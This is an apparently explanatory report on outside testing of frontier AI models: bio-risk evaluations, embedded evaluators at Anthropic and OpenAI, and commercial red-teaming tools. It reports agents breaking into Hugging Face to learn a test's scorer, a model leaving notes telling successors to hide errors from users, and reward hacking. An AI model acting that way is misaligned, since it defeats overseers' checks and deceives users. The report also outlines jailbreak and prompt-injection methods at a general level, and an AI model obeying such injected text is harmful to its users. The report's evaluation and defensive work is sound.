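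Finally, three of SecureBio's scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. They found that the models usually withheld practical detail but would discuss general research directions. SecureBio thought a novice would get limited help from such answers, but an expert might still find them useful. Some refusals weakened when the scientists gave a request an innocent purpose.

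SecureBio didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model. It also couldn't assess how well the finished product would refuse harmful requests, because OpenAI had turned the filter off. Its report therefore doesn't call GPT-5.5 safe or unsafe, and says that help with sophisticated planning by experts "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

The redactions in the published report are small. In one quoted refusal, brackets replace the harmful objective and the names of the tools the model went on to recommend. Readers can see that the refusal contained the answer without learning what it was. This fits the advice in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which lists an evaluation's research question and general scientific field as safe to publish.

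OpenAI gave SecureBio better access to the next model it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, supplying both a launch candidate and a version of it without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The launch candidate refused the task outright, while the version without refusals outperformed every model SecureBio had tested. The method that version found was already known and awkward to use in practice.

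### Flaws that outsiders found

The case for outside testing is stronger if labs fix the problems testers find. Brundage and colleagues cite work by AISI and CAISI as evidence that labs do, and the clearest published examples are from 2025.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, so that CAISI's engineers could learn how the system worked. The engineers later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. Other defences at first seemed to make the flaws useless, but the engineers combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

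Starting in May 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI for months, attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers had unusually deep access, including prototypes of the safeguards, models that did not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the monitor that decided what to block. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters.

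Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters that guard Claude. Their findings included a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting around a model's safety rules across many questions. Anthropic decided a patch wouldn't be enough and restructured the safeguards.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that the system works. AISI has some evidence of its own, though. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by DSIT, the government department AISI belongs to. That would put off a casual troublemaker, but probably not someone prepared to spend a week on it. AISI found a way round the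 safeguards of every system it tested.

Fewer figures are available for 2026. Transformer found multiple vulnerabilities credited to AISI in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, but none credited to CAISI. It infers that AISI is better at finding them. That may be right, but CAISI tests in classified settings and the administration has stopped it from publishing, so it could be finding many vulnerabilities that never appear in a system card.

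SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly, but refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts that SecureBio thought it should block. The best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio doesn't report whether OpenAI addressed the weakness. A published retest would show whether the refusal rate had improved.

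### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, just after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, some evaluators said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they soon reached the lab's limit on how fast the model would answer.

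A cap like this matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. That is easy with short questions, but it may be impossible in a week when each run is an agent working for several hours and other organisations are using the same connection.

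Evaluators also spend some of the week on problems unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that arrive partway through and make the earlier results useless. Sometimes an overloaded provider substitutes a weaker version of the model without telling anyone. Companies often won't promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of their training data, and training on them could spoil the test for the next model. SecureBio's terms forbid such training, but it also keeps some questions private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the ones that others have seen.

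SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra that autumn was even shorter than its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got only four, so it narrowed its assessment. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expects the shortage of time to get worse. Access to a version without refusals, which SecureBio had for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a real improvement, but it doesn't help much when evaluators have no time to use it.

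Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks most of these problems arise because labs give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. An evaluator who insists on four weeks may get none, and the lab can find another who will accept four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, made the same point to NPR and concluded that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A weaker remedy is for evaluators to publish how much time they asked for and how much they got. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra did roughly that, which is how people outside the two organisations know about the missing day.

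Giving outside evaluators more time before release would still leave the period before they receive the model uncovered. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that release is no longer the important moment, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or the lab's own tests. The Hugging Face incident supports at least his point about timing. If the damage had happened in the second month of training, an evaluator who received the model a month before launch would have been too late to help.

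### When outside assessment helps

The Frontier Model Forum thinks outsiders can be useful in three ways. They can confirm a lab's work by repeating its tests or by checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. A reviewer might notice, without running any tests, that a biology test meant to measure the ability to make a weapon measures general microbiology instead. Outsiders can also use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. METR, Apollo and AISI mostly do this second kind of work. Or outsiders can supply expertise the lab lacks, as an extension of its internal team.

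The Forum says outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near a dangerous-capability threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a targeted check of the lab's work may be enough. The Forum wants outside assessment to complement internal testing, not replace it, and wants assessors to receive only the information they need.

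The Forum's approach is mostly sensible, because good evaluators are scarce and shouldn't spend a month on a model that can't do anything dangerous. But the lab usually decides how close the model is to a threshold. If it underestimates the model, it will also ask for too little outside testing, and nobody will be able to notice the mistake. The approach therefore works best for labs whose own capability tests are already accurate.

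Brundage and colleagues want something much more ambitious, in which outsiders audit the whole company and verify its claims using confidential information. They compared this with practice in January 2026:

| | Practice in January 2026 | Full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; details depend on each agreement | Standard public reports, with reasons for redactions |
| Access | Mostly what the public gets, with a few deeper pilots | About what a trusted internal engineer has, in secure settings |
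| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Early norms and individually negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Monitoring | One-off tests with an unknown shelf life | Continuous, with findings downgraded as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly the capabilities of models | The whole organisation, including security and governance |
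| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | All frontier developers |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill | Access and finances secure whatever the findings |
| Evaluators | A few private specialists and government agencies | A mature mix of public and private bodies |

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which they say aren't yet feasible. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

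The sharpest disagreement with the Forum is over access. An auditor given only the minimum necessary information can usually check a specific claim but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody mentioned. An auditor with an engineer's access might find one, but each additional person with that access increases the risk that the model or its secrets will leak. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies that would have to grant more access, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work.

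Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the labs, and they don't want power over AI oversight concentrated in one institution. AISI has hired well and found flaws that the labs then fixed, which partly addresses the first concern. The second is more persuasive after CAISI's year, because its staff kept testing but the White House could remove their director and stop them from publishing their findings.

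## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

In 2026 a few outside evaluators began working in the labs' offices. METR started work at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in July, and by December both companies had agreed to longer arrangements. These visits let outsiders study how a lab uses its models before anyone else can use them, which ordinary testing leaves out.

### What testers can't see from outside

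An outside tester normally has only black-box access to a model. Suppose the company that makes Porter, the imaginary email assistant, uses a new model to work on the company's own software months before release. The danger depends on the model, which servers it can reach, whether a monitor checks what it does there, and whether anyone reads the monitor's warnings. A tester who can only send prompts might learn nothing about those warnings.

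Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) expands on Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that testing before release comes too late. A model with bad aims might run itself without permission or tamper with its successor while still inside the lab. Many risks also depend as much on a lab's procedures and controls as on the model.

Embedded assessments can fill this gap. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators employee-like access, which is roughly what the lab's own risk assessors have. Evaluators usually get this access in the lab's offices. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site.

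Working on site is more secure and also makes surprises easier to follow up. An evaluator who notices a gap in a log can ask the engineer responsible, read the code and run a new test the same afternoon. If an incident happens later, the evaluator already knows the systems and has terms of access in place. The main drawback for the lab is that an evaluator may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or misconduct that could harm the company in court. Staff also have to spend time helping. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage these problems with vetting, supervision, clear rules on publication and cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts.

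An assessment can take place on site and still be shallow. Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that shape it.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of the lab's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; alignment of the models | All three, at a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees doing similar work |
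| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the lab chooses, at intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to set | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a bare statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control |
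| Where to take serious concerns | No formal route, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if those fail |

Continuous work is probably the most demanding of these recommendations. It matters because labs keep changing their models and monitors, so a finding from March may no longer hold in June. The rule on access is also strict. If an evaluator asks for more information, the lab should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

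### The first two visits

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had missed. A single visit isn't enough to determine how many others remained.

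The second visit came after the Hugging Face breach. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate what its agents had done and why. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

METR published the findings on 26 August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

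The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In August one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him and concludes that the study was incomplete. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged the same weakness in their report. The weakness matters most for the finding about the attacking agents' motives, which depends on interpreting what those agents wrote. Other AI agents did much of that interpretation.

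More days would have helped, but Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing when they work together. Even a team with an employee's access and several months would face that problem.

### Three tiers at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Publication was a point of dispute in the talks that followed. Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to an earlier Reuters report cited in the agency's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that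 Anthropic had since become more open.

On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and said it was developing three tiers of outside access.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
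| Second | More information | Their own findings without approval; Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. That informal permission may prove as valuable as the laptops, because employees often know which system everyone distrusts but may never write it down.

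Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the redactions, without revealing the material. According to Reuters, METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News lists the same three as categories Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its reports. Both could be true if METR's staff sometimes come across such material by accident.

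SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio's published terms for testing models before release are stronger, since they don't let a developer cut unfavourable findings. Reviewing confidential reasoning about weapons may justify more caution than testing a model, but the approval requirement also applies to findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture.

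Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and says that two auditors in a large organisation will find real problems only in the areas they have time to reach. He is right that six people can't vouch for a whole lab, but they can answer a narrower question, as one person did in March.

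### METR's November report on research at Anthropic

On 5 November, after about eleven weeks of work, METR published its assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. If AI helps a lab build better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and evaluators and safety teams would have less time to prepare for them. Anthropic's threshold for Opus 5.5 was a sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

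In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

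In July a METR researcher tried to estimate the effect using only what Anthropic had published. Kwa (2026) started from the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Research involves more than writing code, so output can't simply have risen eightfold. A simple textbook model (an illustration, not Kwa's own calculation) shows how to adjust for this. If $C$ is the amount of code, $R$ is everything else that goes into research, and $a$ is the weight of coding, then output is

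$$Y = C^{a}R^{1-a}.$$

If $C$ rises eightfold while $R$ stays the same, $Y$ rises by a factor of $8^a$. That is 2 if coding's weight is one third, and about 2.8 if it is one half.

Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every model he tried. But he assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, so the true figure is lower if AI writes longer or worse code. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

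In November METR estimated that models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months.

Kwa was estimating researchers' output, while this figure measures benchmark gains, which also depend on how much computing power a lab buys and how many people it hires. A company that doubled both might improve its models much faster without any help from AI. If researchers became twice as productive but had to wait for chips, their models might not improve twice as fast. So the 1.9 doesn't prove that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. But it is close enough to the company's threshold of two that a modest error could put the true figure above it. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold would then depend on how much of the rise it attributed to AI, and on whether the rise lasted.

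The assessment also considered what Anthropic's staff reported about their own productivity. A survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May gives good reason to be careful with such reports. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were 1.4- to 2-fold. METR had expected speed to overstate value, and it saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of even the lower figures. In retrospect, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. That the gain grew is easier to believe than the estimates of its size, because people can't observe how they would have worked without AI.

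Readers can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic may have been protecting commercial secrets rather than hiding anything embarrassing. The best evidence of how fast a lab is moving probably includes what it is working on and how well that is going, which its competitors would want to know. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs had told Reuters in October that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what someone needs to assess a model's risks.

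METR's conclusion is still useful because METR doesn't sell models and saw evidence that outsiders normally can't. But anyone who disagrees with how METR weighed that evidence has no way to show that METR is wrong. A right to publish conclusions without approval doesn't solve this problem if the lab can still withhold the evidence behind them.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints. OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which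 it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest pilot, in which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training and controls that keep it or its successors in line. OpenAI's own results give this worry some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

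Apollo is to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim shows why Apollo needs more than the finished model. Apollo and OpenAI found earlier that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. To detect such a change, an evaluator has to compare checkpoints and examine what earned rewards during training. OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and datasets, to share results from training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and to let Apollo query intermediate checkpoints.

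METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It can query checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and which flags OpenAI's monitors raised. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors. They were still discussing its scope two days after the announcement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

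Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining whether the company's own alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for anything else, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

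Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside the lab, since outsiders can't otherwise test those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. A bad finding about an unreleased model could still make a difference if the committee reads the report closely, but the public wouldn't know about the finding or whether OpenAI had acted on it.

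A second assessment should follow in early 2027, with about eight weeks of work and broader access. Transluce would then also see how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

On 12 September Altman pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. METR said then that evaluators would ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions.

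Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the access is "nothing like employee level". The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. His more serious complaint is that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main reason to have embedded evaluators. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who calls the details of METR's assignment "extremely narrow".

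Much of the criticism concerns the rules on conversations. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve management before talking to anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that unrestricted interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an engineer knows that a monitor was off for two weeks, an assessor who can approach anyone might hear about it in casual conversation. An assessor restricted to an approved list has to suspect the gap already, or happen to interview someone who knows about it and will mention it to a visitor whom management selected.

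Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is defensible up to a point, because staff can be wrong and Apollo shouldn't publish gossip, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether the public learns of a true and damaging account. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which discourages unreasonable refusals.

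Some of the sharpest critics used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company recently dismissed, said he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said OpenAI treats auditors in the programme as contractors hired for specific tasks. Both men know the arrangements from inside, but former employees may have grievances.

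In response, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. The industry does lack such standards, but Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without them. Altman's pledge was also specific enough to compare with what OpenAI later offered.

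OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's lowest tier in one respect, the freedom to publish. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything, whereas Apollo and Transluce can publish their own conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to redact Apollo's evidence just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic has given employee-like access to only one organisation, while OpenAI has given more limited access to several, which brings in more specialities but gives no evaluator a view of the whole company.

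By 4 December, Apollo was publicly objecting to how OpenAI was running its pilot. Apollo had earlier called the pilot an ambitious first step but said its terms fell short of Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could test at most part of the first of its four claims and would learn almost nothing about how models behave in internal use. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive result. Apollo still plans to publish two reports, and its agreement lets it list the questions it could not assess.

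## What commercial vendors sell

Most clients of commercial vendors rent their model from a lab, so they can't give testers the access to checkpoints, training records and staff that outside evaluators and labs argued about for much of autumn 2026. A bank that buys Porter, the imaginary email assistant, can change Porter's permissions, its standing instructions and the software around it, but it can't retrain the model. So it pays for tests of the finished product, and often for a second product that its seller says will block whatever the tests find.

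### Scanners and filters

The cheapest product is a scanner, a program that sends prepared attacks to a model or application and counts how many succeed. Some of the best-known scanners are free, including garak, which the chipmaker Nvidia now maintains. Garak has four parts. Generators connect it to the model under test, probes supply the attacks, buffs alter them (by translating them, for example), and detectors search the replies for signs of success. The paper that introduced the program, *garak* (2024), recommends it to security staff who know little about machine learning.

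Promptfoo, whose basic version is also free, suits developers who want to rerun tests whenever they change an application. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Promptfoo's core tests run on the user's own machine and work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial ones, comparing their features and licences without testing them. Of the six commercial sellers, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices, at $149 or $1,499 a month for its two paid plans. Free tools can carry their own risks. The makers of Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, say its web platform has no authentication, so anyone could use the scanner if a company put it on the open internet.

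A runtime filter checks each message going into or out of the live product's model and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Many vendors sell a scanner and a filter together. The scanner shows that Porter follows instructions hidden in an email, and the filter tries to catch such emails before Porter reads them. This appeals to the bank because nobody has to change the model, but it leaves the weakness in place. If Porter can send mail without approval, one hidden instruction that gets past the filter can still leak the invoices. The bank could instead make employees approve every message Porter sends outside, though after a month they might approve messages without reading them.

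### Hired testers and bug bounties

Companies can also hire people to attack their systems. Gray Swan, a firm in Pittsburgh, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It finds some of its testers through the Arena, a public site where people compete to make models break their rules. In the autumn 2026 contest, people used prompt injection to attack AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Models in the public Arena have their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for labs, sometimes with the guardrails off. These are open only to vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

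When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could jailbreak every vendor's models. Some open Chinese models took only minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever attacker could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent today may require building a fake website or planting a forum post. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do this. About 15,000 people joined the Arena's community, and he thinks the number would be falling if the firm hadn't worked to keep them interested. Fredrikson sells access to such people, so he has a reason to call them scarce. But his account fits OpenAI's results for Astra, which resisted Gray Swan's attacks much better than its predecessor had.

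Data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI mainly supply labs with large numbers of people to write and grade text, and some of that work is red teaming. The lab writes the instructions, decides what counts as a harmful answer and keeps the results, so these workers are closer to extra staff than to outside assessors.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders only for the flaws they find. It publishes what they may attack and how much it will pay, and a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd handles the reports. Software companies have used bounties for years, but people in the business disagree about how well they suit AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding flaws in software. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit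 Humane Intelligence, thought AI was harder because the systems are probabilistic and their harms are difficult to define. Each is right about some flaws. A bounty hunter can prove that Porter leaked an invoice, but can't prove with a single screenshot that it gives slightly worse financial advice to women.

It isn't always clear who should receive the report, either. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the same workshop that a flaw in a model's developer interface affects every company that builds on it. Someone who found such a flaw through Porter could report it to the bank, Porter's maker or the lab, and each might reasonably refer them to another.

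Ilona Cohen of HackerOne uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" to mean protecting the outside world from AI. Most vendors sell AI security. Exceptions include Irregular and Vals AI, which evaluate frontier models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal activity.

### An engagement from scope to retest

Suppose the bank wants to give Porter to 5,000 employees and hires a vendor to attack it first. The bank and the vendor start by setting the scope, agreeing on which version the testers will attack, which accounts and documents they may touch, and what counts as a failure, such as Porter sending a document outside the bank without asking. The vendor would normally work on a copy filled with invented mail, because a successful attack on the live system would be a data breach.

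The vendor then chooses attacks from its library. Sellers often quote the size of these libraries, but they count different things. Dreadnode's platform has more than 100 attack methods, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026). Zscaler (2025) counts more than 5,000 attack simulations at SPLX, and F5 counts more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month at CalypsoAI. Check Point (2025) counts over 80 million "adversarial patterns" from Gandalf, a public hacking game run by Lakera.

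Such numbers can grow quickly. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an academic paper, turned 720 requests, 100 of them harmless, into 6,406 prompts. It used 13 techniques, including codes, obscure languages and role-play, to make up to nine disguised versions of each request. The bank would learn more by asking how many different techniques a library contains, and how many of them suit an assistant that reads email, than by asking for the number of prompts.

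Prepared attacks can't react to Porter's replies, so the vendor may add an attacking model. According to *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), the scanner Giskard takes a description of the application, uses one model to write rules the application should follow, and uses another to write prompts that might break them. Microsoft's PyRIT can continue a conversation until the attack works or it reaches a set limit. If Porter ignored an email that bluntly told it to forward ten invoices, an attacking model could rewrite the request as a reminder from the accounts department and try again.

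A judge then decides whether each attack worked. Simple judges search the reply for particular words or patterns, while others are language models that assess it. The outgoing mail log is probably the best check for stolen invoices, but some failures leave no such record. If an employee asks about a colleague's salary, somebody has to decide whether a vague answer reveals too much. A word search might also count an answer as safe because it opens with a refusal, even if it then gives the figure. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 do something very similar.

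The vendor's report gives the attack success rate, ranks the failures by severity and ideally shows how to reproduce them. After the bank makes changes, the vendor tests again. A good retest includes new variants of the attacks that worked, because a filter that has only learned to recognise the original emails would pass if the vendor just replayed them.

### How to read an attack success rate

Repeated attempts can make even a low attack success rate dangerous. If each email has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends Porter 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. But a 1% rate could also mean that one attack in a library of 100 works every time and the other 99 never do. Repeating a failed attack would then be useless, but an attacker who knew the right one would always succeed. The bank could block that single attack fairly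 easily, whereas a small weakness to every attack might require changes to Porter's permissions. To tell which problem it has, the bank needs the results for each attack.

The judge also makes mistakes, and false alarms matter most when the product is good. Take 10,000 attacks, of which 1%, or 100, really succeed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It then flags 90 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so the share of its flags that are false is

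$$\frac{198}{90+198}\approx 0.69.$$

About two thirds of the flags are false, and the reported success rate would be 2.88%, nearly three times the true one. If the bank then fixed every real flaw, the retest would still show a 2% success rate, so most of the problem would appear to remain. The same judge's errors would distort the results much less for a more vulnerable product. If half the attacks succeeded, only about 2% of the flags would be false.

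A vendor that knows its judge's error rates can correct the result. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, then

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{s-f}.$$

For the numbers above, this gives 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same report would imply a true rate of only 0.43%. Having a person read the flagged replies is safer, and is manageable for 288 replies but less so for a scanner that runs every night. The person would also have to read a sample of the unflagged replies to find successes that the judge missed.

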